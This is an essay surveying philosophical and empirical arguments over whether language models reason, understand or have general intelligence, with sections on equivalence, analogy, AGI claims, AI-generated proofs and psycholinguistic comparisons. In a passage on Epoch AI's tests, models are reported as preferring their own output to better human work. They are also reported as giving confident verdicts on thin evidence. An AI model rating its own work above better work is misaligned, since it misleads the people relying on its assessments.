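# Arguments from functional similarity between AI systems and human cognition

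## What an argument from functional similarity claims

An argument from functional similarity claims that an AI system has a human capacity because something it does plays the same role that the capacity plays in people. For example, people often say that a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, reasoned its way to an answer, understood a question or remembered what a user mentioned earlier. Such descriptions usually rest on this kind of argument, even when nobody states it. People answer questions, solve mathematical problems and carry on long conversations by reasoning, understanding and remembering. The model does these things too, so the argument concludes that it also reasons, understands or remembers.

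The quarrel over such arguments is older than the machines. In the seventeenth century Descartes held that no machine could arrange its words so as to answer meaningfully whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, start from that passage because language models appear to challenge it. They describe a debate in which one researcher takes a system for intelligent, another takes the same system for a pattern-matching device, and the two have no agreed way to settle the matter. Some of this comes from loose words, since "reasoning" and "understanding" mean different things in different disciplines. Some of it comes from the argument, which looks simpler than it is. In steps, it runs:

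1. People do X by exercising capacity C.
2. The model does X, or does something that plays the same role.
3. So the model has C.

Suppose X is solving an unfamiliar logic puzzle and C is reasoning. The word "by" in step 1 then means that reasoning causes the solution in people. What counts as "the same role" in step 2 depends on how one describes the behaviour. A thin description of a capacity covers only what it achieves, in this case a solved puzzle. A detailed one also covers how it does so, from what inputs and within what limits, which for a person include a short working memory and a few minutes of patience. Step 2 is easy to satisfy under a thin description, but it then supports step 3 less.

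### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network, a web of simple numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength, or weights. Developers do not program its behaviour rule by rule. They train it: an algorithm adjusts the weights, example after example, so as to reduce a measured error. The model works on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. In the first stage, pretraining, its task is to predict the next token in trillions of words of text and code. Given a sequence, it computes a probability for each token that could follow:

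P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", the model might assign the highest probability to "be". To produce text, the software picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text plausibly but follows instructions badly. Developers then adapt it for use through post-training, in which they train it on sample prompts with good responses and then on people's rankings of its own responses. To make a reasoning model, they also reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check. Such a model writes a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, before its answer. The trace consists of tokens like any other output, and each token depends on the ones before it, so the trace can change the answer. However, it may not accurately describe how the model reached that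 answer.

Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy", their term for concluding, from the fact that a model was trained to predict tokens, that it does nothing else. This inference ignores post-training and mistakes the training objective for a full description of what the system does. Avoiding the fallacy removes one quick way to dismiss functional similarity arguments, but it gives no positive reason to accept one.

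### Three conclusions that run together

Step 3 is the claim that the model has the capacity. Writers often add, sometimes in the same sentence, that the model works the way human cognition does or that it helps explain human cognition. These three claims need different evidence.

An aeroplane flies, but not in the way a bird does, since its wings do not flap. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* to argue that an artefact built on other principles does not explain its natural counterpart. The comparison is slightly too simple, because lift acts on both kinds of wing and an ornithologist can learn something from an engineer. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) imagines humans meeting Martians whose behaviour is indistinguishable from their own, then learning from the psychologists of both planets that Martian minds run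 on very different mechanisms. Anyone who still considers the Martians intelligent accepts that they have the same capacity as humans but denies that they work in the same way.

Centaur is a real case that involves all three claims. Binz and colleagues built it by further training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 70B on more than ten million decisions that people had made in 160 psychological experiments. It predicts participants' choices well across many kinds of task, and its builders present it as a candidate for a unified model of human cognition. Da Pelo and colleagues object that agreement with human responses is to be expected because the training rewarded it, and that a great many internal organisations could produce the same responses. They use the term "ascription fallacy" for inferring from human-level performance that a system works the way people do. They also tested other language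 models on one well-studied decision task. Given retrieved documents about the task's structure but no special training on it, these models fitted human choices about as well as Centaur did. The result shows that a close fit is easier to achieve than it had seemed, but evidence about Centaur's internal workings would be needed to show that it works differently from people.

A model may also help to explain people without working as they do. Linguists in the tradition of Noam Chomsky long held that nobody could learn the structure of a language from the statistics of text alone. Language models have learned a good deal of grammar in roughly that way, and Millière and Buckner argue that this challenges the claim that such learning is impossible in principle. They don't draw a conclusion about children, who hear speech rather than read tokens and encounter far fewer words than any large model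 does. The model is relevant to a theory of human language because it shows what can be learned from data, however children learn.

### Levels and equivalence

Whether two systems "do the same thing" depends on the level at which we describe them. In 1982, the vision scientist David Marr proposed three levels: the task a system performs, the algorithm (step-by-step procedure) it uses, and the physical implementation of that algorithm. Two machines can be alike at one level and differ at another. LibreTexts' *The Cognitive Vocabulary* gives the example of electromechanical and digital computers, which are physically different but belong to the same class under a more abstract description. *What is Cognitive Science?*, by the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, divides the levels slightly differently and illustrates their use with a calculator. The calculator's machinery explains why its printing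 is faint, but its method explains why it takes longer to compute the logarithm of a large number than of a small one, when addition takes the same time for both.

Two systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also use the same procedure. *On Fodor's Distinction Between Strong and Weak Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (Rosenberg and Mackintosh, 1973) credits the distinction to the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and Pylyshyn later built much of his account of cognitive science on it. The philosopher David Buller writes in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* that for two procedures to be the same, each intermediate state in one must correspond to exactly one in the other, and whenever the first moves from one state to the next, the second must move between the matching states.

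Bubble sort and merge sort can both put eight numbers in order. Bubble sort goes along the list, compares each number with its neighbour, swaps the two if they are in the wrong order, and then starts again. Each pass leaves the largest remaining number in its final place, so the passes take 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 comparisons, or 28 in the worst case. Merge sort splits the list into single numbers and joins them up in order. Making four pairs takes one comparison each, joining the pairs into two fours takes at most three each, and joining the fours takes at most seven, so the worst case is 4 + 6 + 7, or 17. Both procedures always return the same ordered list, so they are weakly equivalent, but no state-by-state matching will make them strongly equivalent. In Marr's terms, they perform the same task with different algorithms, and either could run on a chip or be done by a clerk with numbered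 cards.

An observer who sees only the finished lists cannot tell which procedure sorted them, but one who also times the sorting might. If the eight numbers arrive already in order, a bubble sort that stops after a pass without swaps needs only 7 comparisons, while merge sort still needs 12, so the procedure that is slower on the worst list is faster on this one. Psychologists use similar timing evidence to study people. Buller cites a 1966 experiment by Saul Sternberg, who showed people lists of one to six digits and then asked whether a given digit had been on the list. Answers took longer as the list grew, but the digit's position in the list made no difference. The subjects seemed to search the whole list in memory even after finding the digit. A designer would probably have made the search stop at that point, which is a reason not to assume that people and a well-built machine will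 use the same procedure just because it is efficient.

Few comparisons between models and people show even weak equivalence, which requires the same outputs, including the same wrong answers. A model that solves more puzzles than people do, or fails on different ones, does not meet this standard. Arguments from functional similarity therefore tend to rely on the looser standard of success at the same kind of task. Such success may be enough to show that the model has the same capacity as people, depending on how much two systems must share to have the same capacity. People who accept multiple realizability, the claim that different physical systems can produce the same mental state or capacity, at least do not require the systems to be made of the same material.

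The claim that the model works as people do requires strong equivalence, or something close to it. How close is hard to say. Da Pelo and colleagues cite an old remark by Pylyshyn that a model under no restrictions could be any computer program, while a model under every possible restriction would be a whole human being. Anyone making the claim has to choose a level of detail between these extremes and defend it.

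Writers disagree about whether reproducing intelligent behaviour explains it. Pylyshyn holds that it does not, because computers do arithmetic with binary operations that no schoolchild uses. The philosopher Owen Flanagan would count any program that gives the right outputs and fits the evidence as a genuine explanation. Buller objects that two such programs imply incompatible accounts of what happens between input and output, and at most one of them can be true of the system. Buller seems to be right if the aim is to learn how people think, though Flanagan's standard suits someone who only wants to predict what people will do.

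### Which differences matter

A functional similarity argument is an argument from analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) sets out the form: one thing resembles another in known respects, the first has some further feature, and so the second has that feature too. Here the first thing is people and the second is the model. The similarities never make the conclusion certain, but they can support it to varying degrees, or not at all.

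The philosopher of science Mary Hesse, writing in 1966, sorted the contents of an analogy into known similarities, known differences and points not yet examined. Bartha (2015), in *Analogy in the natural sciences*, reproduces her simplest case, a comparison by someone who wonders whether there are humans on the moon. Her scheme fits the logic puzzle as well:

| | Earth | Moon | People | Language model |
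|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known similarity | spherical | spherical | solve new logic puzzles | solves new logic puzzles |
| Known difference | atmosphere | no atmosphere | learn language mainly from speech | learns from trillions of words of text and code |
| Not yet examined | humans | ? | reason their way to the solution | ? |

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, nobody has ever found an acceptable rule for inferences from analogy, and counting similarities and differences fails because many similarities have nothing to do with the conclusion. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid used roughly this kind of counting to argue for life on other planets. He noted that they orbit the sun, get their light from it and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and that several have moons.

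Nelson Goodman made a more radical complaint in a 1972 essay, translated into French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance* (2020). He points out that any two things share some property, so to call them similar is to say almost nothing. Counting shared properties does not help, because if every class of things counts as a property, then any two things in a universe of n things share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² properties, the same number as every other pair. Which properties count depends on somebody's purpose. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander notices the shape and colour of the bags, the pilot cares about their weight, and a passenger cares about where they are going. Medin, Goldstone and Gentner (1993), in *Respects for Similarity*, sum up his demand that whoever calls two things similar must say "in what respects".

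Goodman also argues that once someone names the respect in which two things are similar, the word "similar" adds nothing. "The model is similar to a person in that it solves logic puzzles" just means that both solve logic puzzles. Psychologists have since answered part of his complaint with measures of similarity whose weights change with the context, but someone still has to justify the weights. In a functional similarity argument like this one, any support for the conclusion that the model reasons comes from the link between solving puzzles and reasoning, not from the resemblance itself.

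Bartha's account of analogy starts from that link. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, a good argument must first explain how the known similarity connects with the feature in question in the familiar case. There must also be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, and no known difference that would break it. For example, the moon's lack of air defeats the argument that humans could live there, because humans need to breathe. Hesse had required more generally that the new case not lack any "essential" property of the familiar one, but what is essential depends on the argument. A square has the largest area of any rectangle with the same perimeter, which suggests by analogy that a cube has the largest volume of any box with the same surface area. Boxes have one more dimension than rectangles, but that difference alone is no reason to reject the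 guess. One has to check whether the proof for the square uses anything that boxes lack.

A relevant difference is one that weakens the link between the observed similarity and the conclusion drawn from it. Suppose a model passes a medical licensing examination. A pass is good evidence that a person knows medicine, largely because nobody can memorize the answers to every question that might come up. If the model's training text contained the questions, or close copies of them, that reason no longer applies, and the difference in training matters a great deal. The model's running on silicon has no obvious bearing on whether it knows medicine, but it could matter to a different conclusion from the same result, such as that the model will show how a stroke disrupts a doctor's knowledge.

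### Performance and competence

The examination also shows a gap between performance, which is what a system does on a test, and competence, which is the underlying ability the test is meant to reveal. Step 2 of the argument is usually about performance, while step 3 is about competence. Millière and Buckner treat performance as evidence for competence that further facts can overturn, by showing either that a system that did well lacks the competence or that one that did badly has it.

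A model can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. One grammar test gives a model the words "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities it assigns to "are" and "is". The correct verb is "are", because the subject is "keys". A model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would choose "is" and fail. It would pass if the phrase were "The keys to the cabinets", so that version can't show whether a model tracks the subject of a sentence. Modern models do well on the harder version and on many other constructions where similar shortcuts fail, which is much better evidence of grammatical competence than fluent prose.

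Failure can also mislead, because a system may have an ability and still fail at a task that uses it. A person who knows how to multiply can lose track of a long multiplication in her head, and this doesn't show that she can't multiply. Earlier language models often miscounted the letters in a word. They received text as tokens, many of them several letters long, so they had no direct access to the spelling, and their mistakes were weak evidence about whether they could count.

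## The view that behaviour is enough

We usually judge people's competence by their performance. A teacher can find out whether a pupil can do long division by setting some problems and marking the answers, without knowing what happens in the pupil's brain. Some philosophers and scientists think that any behaviour that would convince us a person can reason should also convince us that a machine can.

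The mathematician Alan Turing made the classic proposal of this kind in 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He found the question "Can machines think?" too vague to be worth discussing and replaced it with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that within about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Some critics said that a machine could play well without having thoughts. Turing replied that we can't observe other people's thoughts either, but politely assume that everyone thinks. He expected most critics to drop their objection rather than doubt every mind but their own.

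Machines have since done much better than Turing predicted. Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that in a March 2025 test at its San Diego campus, interrogators choosing between the language model GPT-4.5 and a real person took the model for the human 73 per cent of the time.

Turing had offered a test, and in essays from 1971 onwards the philosopher Daniel Dennett offered an account of what belief is. He distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: applying physics, considering what its designer built it to do, or treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing chess against a computer can't trace its circuits and has probably never seen its program, so she predicts its moves by assuming that it wants to win and has noticed her undefended queen. One could also describe a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, but this predicts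 nothing that physics doesn't predict just as easily. For Dennett, a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour reliably and across many situations. He didn't think any further fact about the system's insides could show that it lacked them.

### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, applied this way of thinking to current language models. The four researchers, who work in philosophy, linguistics, computer science and data science, published their article in the journal Nature in February. Their argument has five steps:

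1. General intelligence is the ability to do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do".
2. Individual people have it, although none of them is perfect or good at everything.
3. We credit people with it because of what they say and do, and we should judge machines by the same standard.
4. Current language models say and do the same kinds of thing.
5. The best explanation is that they have general intelligence too.

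The definition requires both breadth, which is ability in mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth, which is strong performance in each. A pocket calculator has depth in arithmetic but no breadth. Johnson describes three tiers of evidence for step 4. The lowest tier is basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold medals at olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. The superhuman tier is revolutionary discoveries, which hardly any person makes. In February, Chen and colleagues said that models had reached the lower two tiers and argued that nobody should require the third, since we don't require it of each other.

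Step 5 is an inference to the best explanation, like a doctor's inference from symptoms to a disease. No single test proves the diagnosis. A memorized answer could explain one success, but memorization becomes a worse explanation as successes accumulate on unrelated tasks. In a passage quoted in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, Chen and colleagues defend the parallel with people by arguing that when we assess others, we don't "attempt to peer inside their heads". They also take Turing to be on their side, although their argument doesn't depend on his support. In a comment on the post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran doubts that Turing agrees with them, because Turing's paper hardly uses the word "intelligence" after its title and asks only whether machines can think.

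Chen and colleagues answer ten objections, and their replies vary in quality. One objection is that language models have no world model, meaning no internal representation of their physical surroundings. Chen and colleagues reply that having a world model requires only the ability to say what would happen if circumstances were different. A system that correctly predicts what a full glass will do on a tilting table would then have one, at least for glasses and tables. This definition is thin, because a critic may mean an internal structure that produces the predictions. Such a critic can accept every correct answer as evidence for that structure and still ask whether it exists.

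Chen and colleagues answer the objection that intelligence needs a body by saying that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it answered questions by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. Hawking, however, did have a body. Daniel Story, another commenter at Daily Nous, points out that Chen and colleagues call the demand for a body anthropocentric but define general intelligence by what humans can do, which arguably includes controlling a hand. They could exclude motor control from the list of cognitive tasks, but they would need a reason other than language models' lack of hands.

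Chen and colleagues' weakest reply is to the objection that children pick up concepts from a few examples, while models need enormous amounts of data. They answer that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a single year. The two do play equally well, but the nine-year difference would be a reason to think the faster learner is more intelligent.

### From answers to beliefs

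Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, reach a more ambitious conclusion from a simpler starting point. They treat it as a plain observation that when someone asks ChatGPT for the capital of France, it understands the question and answers "Paris". They then argue that answering questions implies other mental states and abilities. Whatever reliably answers questions on a topic knows things about that topic, and whatever knows something also believes it. Answering is an action, actions involve intentions, and intentions involve goals. Anything that picks its actions to suit its goals can reason. They conclude that ChatGPT is a full cognitive agent with beliefs, desires and plans.

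Dennett would say that the right pattern of behaviour is all there is to having a belief. Cappelen and Dever treat each link only as strong evidence, which other evidence could outweigh. To defend the links, they imagine Adam, who agrees that the chatbot Claude has correctly told him the capital of Spain but denies that Claude knows it. If Adam reasons this way about everyone, he can no longer learn anything from a student's examination. If he reasons this way only about Claude, he has to justify the exception and explain why Claude keeps getting the answers right.

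Adam has a better defence than they acknowledge. A railway timetable answers questions in one sense, and nobody infers that it has beliefs. If ChatGPT answers questions only in this sense, we can't infer that it knows anything. If it answers them in the sense that a person does, we can infer knowledge, but a sceptic will no longer accept that ChatGPT answers questions.

Cappelen and Dever reply that people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. They would put our accuracy at well over 99 per cent, since hardly anyone mistakes a neighbour for a mindless object or a refrigerator for a thinker. They acknowledge ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that produced canned replies by simple rules, but point out that people soon saw through it. By contrast, millions have talked to current models at length and still describe them as understanding and answering.

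But neighbours and refrigerators are easy cases. Until recently, only people could hold a long conversation, so a method that merely detected people would have had the same record. Cappelen and Dever reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unfamiliar bodies. This shows how widely we attribute minds, but not that we are right to, because the author of a story has already decided which creatures have them. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, compares the situation to buying fruit. A glance is normally enough to tell that an apple grew on a tree, but not for a shopper who knows that many people have been working hard to make convincing imitations.

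### A machine that looks up every reply

Block's 1981 paper, the source of the Martians who behave exactly like humans, also describes a machine he designed as a counterexample to Turing's test. Its programmers set a maximum length for a conversation and write down every conversation of that length in which the machine's side makes sense. Whenever the interrogator types something, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can match a person in any typed test within that length. Block thought it had about as much intelligence as a toaster, because the programmers had done all the thinking behind its replies.

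Nobody could build it. Suppose that the interrogator had only 1,000 possible messages to choose from at each turn and took 30 turns. The machine would need a reply for every possible sequence of messages:

1,000 + 1,000² + … + 1,000³⁰ ≈ 10⁹⁰

The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Maudlin objects that the table's size is irrelevant, and he is right if the view is meant as a definition of intelligence. If intelligence consisted in producing the right outputs, the table would be intelligent whether or not it could fit into the universe. Dennett's account, taken strictly, has the same problem.

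An argument from evidence can survive a merely possible counterexample. Cappelen and Dever imagine finding Jones beside a corpse with a knife in his hand. He could conceivably be innocent, but that bare possibility is no reason to stop suspecting him. This reasoning is weaker when the alternative is known to happen often, and language models do sometimes copy. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that models reproduce some passages of their training text word for word, but also that they write text found nowhere in it and can memorize only a limited amount. No computer could hold more than a tiny fraction of Block's table, so a model that handles an open-ended conversation must somehow work out most of its replies.

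That is the best answer to Block, who judged his machine unintelligent because it only looked things up. A language model does not work that way. Maudlin still objects that if one unintelligent system can produce the right behaviour, smaller ones might too. They might, but Block's example doesn't help us recognize them. The answer does weaken the view, because it relies on a fact about the machine's memory as well as on its conversation. The defensible claim is therefore that behaviour is enough given some modest knowledge of what kind of machine produced it.

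### Whether only one of them is a black box

Chen and colleagues judge both people and language models by their behaviour, without considering what produces it. Vannacci (2026), in a letter in Nature titled *AI and the human mind*, calls this symmetry fictitious. We got the concept of intelligence from people, and we have no alternative explanation for their intelligent behaviour. But engineers built language models and know the principle on which they operate, the statistical optimization of token prediction. Vannacci considers this a sufficient explanation of what the models do, so there is no need to add intelligence. To establish general intelligence in a machine, one would have to show that its known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

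This comes close to the redescription fallacy, because knowing how engineers trained a model is very different from knowing how it solves a given problem. Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the Nature article, says in Johnson's report that researchers do not understand why they succeeded in building such capable systems. Cappelen and Dever add that someone who says token prediction explains everything a model does must decide whether "everything" includes understanding questions. If it does, the model understands questions and prediction is just how it does so, but if it doesn't, the sceptic has assumed from the start that the model does not understand them.

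Vannacci's standard also has an odd consequence. Suppose neuroscientists could one day trace every remark a person makes to the activity of her neurons. A known mechanism would fully account for her behaviour, but she would be no less intelligent than before. One could exempt people on the ground that the concept of intelligence came from them, but then they would count as intelligent only because of the exemption, and octopuses and aliens would need one too. Behaviour can have a complete mechanistic explanation and still have a psychological one, much as a chess computer's circuits and its plan to take the queen can both explain the same move.

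Maudlin defends a more modest asymmetry that is harder to dismiss. Each of us understands intelligence first from our own case. When another person gives a sensible answer, we know that a brain much like ours produced it, and this is legitimate evidence about how they reached it. We have no such evidence for a computer's answer. Extra caution about the computer is ordinary good practice, because it takes account of everything we know, though Chen and colleagues would call it bias. We also know that developers trained the models on vast amounts of human writing, so output that looks intelligent has a specific alternative explanation, namely that people did the thinking and the model reproduces it. The best reply is to look for behaviour that this alternative can't explain, such as a correct answer to a question that nobody had answered before.

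### Benchmarks, proofs and office work

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus did not think any model had supplied such evidence. Their essay *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of their reply in Nature, accuses Chen and colleagues of redefining artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term that originally meant robust and flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply, also objects to a slip from "general intelligence" to "AGI". High scores on benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, do not show flexibility, because developers can train models on the tests or on very similar material. Turing's game has the same weakness. In 2014 Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old boy from Ukraine, fooled enough judges for its promoters to announce that it had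 passed.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. Trained pigeons can sort photographs with people in them from those without, even when the photographs are new to them, but this doesn't show that they can reason about people. In a study of news sources, language models often gave the same final ratings as human evaluators. But when evidence was thin or contradictory, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident verdicts.

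These examples count against the ascription fallacy, the inference from equal results to the conclusion that models work as people do. They count less against Chen and colleagues, who say that intelligence need not follow the human pattern. They also don't show that behaviour is a poor guide. Withholding judgment and a pigeon's failure at everything except sorting photographs are both behaviour, and researchers found the difference in each case by observing more of what the subject did. Defenders of the behavioural view can welcome such tests, provided they accept the results.

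One part of the reply has become less convincing. Models had already solved some of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. Quattrociocchi and colleagues discounted these proofs because some of the problems were merely obscure and the models had mostly searched through known techniques and recombined them. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had refuted Erdős's 1946 "unit distance" conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Quanta Magazine called the result innovative and the first historically significant proof from an AI model, although mathematicians improved on it within weeks.

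On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, one of the most famous open questions in theoretical computer science. The conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns puzzles in which each variable can take one of k values and each constraint links two variables, so that the value of either fixes the value of the other. If some assignment satisfies every constraint, you can find it easily by trying each value for one variable and following the consequences. The task becomes difficult when a few constraints have to fail. According to the conjecture, for any small ε, if k is large enough, it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which at least 1 − ε of the constraints can hold together from puzzles in which at most ε can. "NP-hard" means that a fast method for this task would also give fast methods for thousands of problems that appear to have none. Quanta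 Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) summarises the conjecture as the claim that some such problems are extremely hard even to approximate poorly.

The program Lean has checked a version of the proof. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, reports the first impressions of his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years. She found that it "invents a completely new bizarre code" (a redundant way of writing information so that a few spot checks reveal errors). She also found the paper almost impossible to read without AI help and many of its citations irrelevant. Like most proofs, this one draws on earlier work, but "recombining known techniques" is no longer a plausible summary of what AI can do in mathematics. The model also could not have copied the answer, because none existed. A person who produced this proof would get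 full credit for mathematical reasoning without anyone first examining how her brain works.

Other parts of the objection have held up better. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models lack persistent goals of their own. Chen and colleagues largely concede this but reply that an oracle who speaks only when asked could still be intelligent, so even a deep proof won't settle that dispute. There is also new evidence for the complaint about flexibility. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that in November the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for employees on any task. Tasks in the previous round included designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first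 attempts and miss the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

These results come from different models, so they don't show that any one model is brilliant at proofs and hopeless at office work. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) notes that the October proofs came from an unreleased OpenAI model, while Epoch tested six other models. The unreleased model might or might not do better at office work. Most people would also fail Epoch's standard on most of the tasks, and Chen and colleagues claim only that models have the general intelligence of an individual human being. Nor does failure show that the models lack beliefs or goals. Cappelen and Dever point out that children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and nobody concludes that they have no minds.

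The Epoch results are a bigger problem for the inference from many successes to general ability. The six models that fell short in November included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's index of benchmarks. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders in the previous round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average. The researchers attribute the gap between benchmark scores and real work partly to benchmarks favouring tasks that are easy to grade. Formal proofs are among the easiest tasks to grade, since a program can check them. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a mathematician who proved the Unique Games Conjecture could almost certainly also pick out the main findings of a short report. We rely on this tendency when we judge a person's general ability from a handful of tests, but we have much less reason to rely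 on it for a language model.

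## The view that models and people process information alike

Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, comes much closer to claiming that models think the way people do than Chen and colleagues, who never claimed it. In *AI and the Retreat of Mysterianism About the Mind*, Sripada (2026) thinks it more likely that people and models have converged on some of the same principles, though he allows that models might produce fluent language by mechanisms quite unlike ours. On the physicist Sean Carroll's Mindscape Podcast, he called models our "cognitive cousins". His claim is about how models work as well as what they achieve, but it covers broad principles rather than every step, so it isn't a claim of strong equivalence.

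Sripada's case starts with prediction. In pretraining, every token of text supplies a correction to the model's weights, without anyone having to label the data. Sripada calls prediction "the mother of all training signals" and thinks that brains rely on it too. He cites a 1980 experiment by Marta Kutas and Steven Hillyard, who had people read sentences like "He spread the warm bread with socks". Electrodes on the readers' scalps registered a strong response to "socks" within a few hundred milliseconds, which suggests that they had already formed an expectation. The comparison with models also depends on people learning language by correcting such expectations, which the experiment doesn't show.

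Sripada says that in 2010 he would have attributed the division between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking to evolution. He now suspects that it follows from prediction, and that any system that predicts well enough will tend to have it. If so, models should share human peculiarities that no developer tried to give them. Psychologists have documented such peculiarities for decades, and Sripada lists several that models reproduce. These are more interesting than shared successes, which any working method could produce, because an odd mistake may point to a particular method.

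### Sentences that mislead or overload readers

Most people who read "The horse raced past the barn fell" get stuck at the last word because they have taken "raced" as the main verb, when the sentence is about a horse that somebody raced past a barn. Psychologists call this a garden-path sentence, and usually explain the difficulty by saying that people interpret a sentence word by word and sometimes have to go back.

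A language model's surprisal at a word can be compared with the time people take to read it. Surprisal is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives the word, so a word with a probability of 1/16 has a surprisal of 4 bits. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (Timkey, Dillon and Linzen, 2026) discusses sentences like "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef", in which readers learn at "was" that somebody fed lamb to the girl. In an experiment by Huang and colleagues, readers spent over 300 milliseconds longer on "was" and the next two words than when the sentence began "The girl who was fed the lamb". GPT-2's surprisal on the same words rises by about 4 bits. Each extra bit normally goes with about 2 milliseconds of extra reading time, so GPT-2 correctly predicts a delay, but one of only about 8 milliseconds, which is too small by a factor of nearly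 40.

Perhaps people can keep fewer interpretations in mind than a model can. Timkey and colleagues tested this with a model that works out explicit grammatical structures, reducing the number of interpretations it could hold at once from 1,000 to one. The predicted delay grew but stayed far smaller than the human one, even when they removed the correct interpretation by hand. Readers probably do something that next-word prediction leaves out, such as reworking the sentence. *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) replies that models can fit the human delays, even on new garden-path sentences, after further training to match reading times on others. This helps defend the idea that reading difficulty comes from prediction. It gives less support to Sripada's argument, which requires the effect to arise by itself, because the training rewarded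 the match, as it did with Centaur.

Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2025), in *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures*, tested how well people and 31 models understood structurally complex sentences. On sentences like "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", only 13.3 per cent of people correctly denied that the man hunted the deer. GPT-5 scored 32 per cent at a low reasoning setting and 87 per cent at a high one. The misleading grammar seems to explain little of the human error, because people still scored only about 19 per cent on control sentences without it, such as "The deer ran into the woods while the man hunted". Most of them seem to have assumed that a man hunting near a deer is hunting the deer. A model could learn the same assumption from text about hunting, so its wrong answers could come from that assumption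 or from misreading the grammar.

Centre-embedded sentences put one clause inside another, as in "The man that the teacher that the student liked called sat". This sentence is grammatical and means that the student liked the teacher, who called the man, who sat. People could say whom the student liked only 32.3 per cent of the time, while GPT-5 scored 98 per cent. People do worse on these sentences than on simpler rewordings, but most of the strongest models did equally well on both. Amouyal and colleagues found the human pattern mainly in models that were strong enough for the easy version but not for the hard one. People were also at a disadvantage because they saw each word for only 0.4 seconds and couldn't look back, while a model has the whole sentence available throughout.

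People struggle with sentences that have many embedded clauses, and the usual explanation is that they know the grammar but run out of memory while applying it. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) argues that current models offer no good explanation of why each added clause makes a sentence harder. Some models may struggle for a different reason than people do. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) tested three models without reasoning traces on sentences with one to six embedded clauses, and accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to between 24 and 52 per cent. From three clauses on, the models did better when the events were plausible, such as a spider catching a fly, than when they were absurd. This gap grew with depth, and the models seem to have fallen back on what usually happens in the world. Among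 24 human volunteers, plausibility sometimes helped and sometimes hurt. That sample is too small to establish a difference between people and models, though the models' falling accuracy doesn't establish that they process sentences as people do.

### Lists and crowded pictures

People who hear a list of words tend to remember the first and last ones best. *Lost in the Middle* (2023) reports a similar U-shaped curve in language models, which used information at the start or end of a long input better than information in the middle. This was surprising because transformers, the networks behind these models, can in principle retrieve any token in their input equally well. In *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023), Pythia models had to recall lists of 20 facts. All did better on the first facts, and some also did better on the last. According to *Emergence of Episodic Memory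 in Transformers* (2025), such effects develop during training, which fits Sripada's view that nobody has to build them in.

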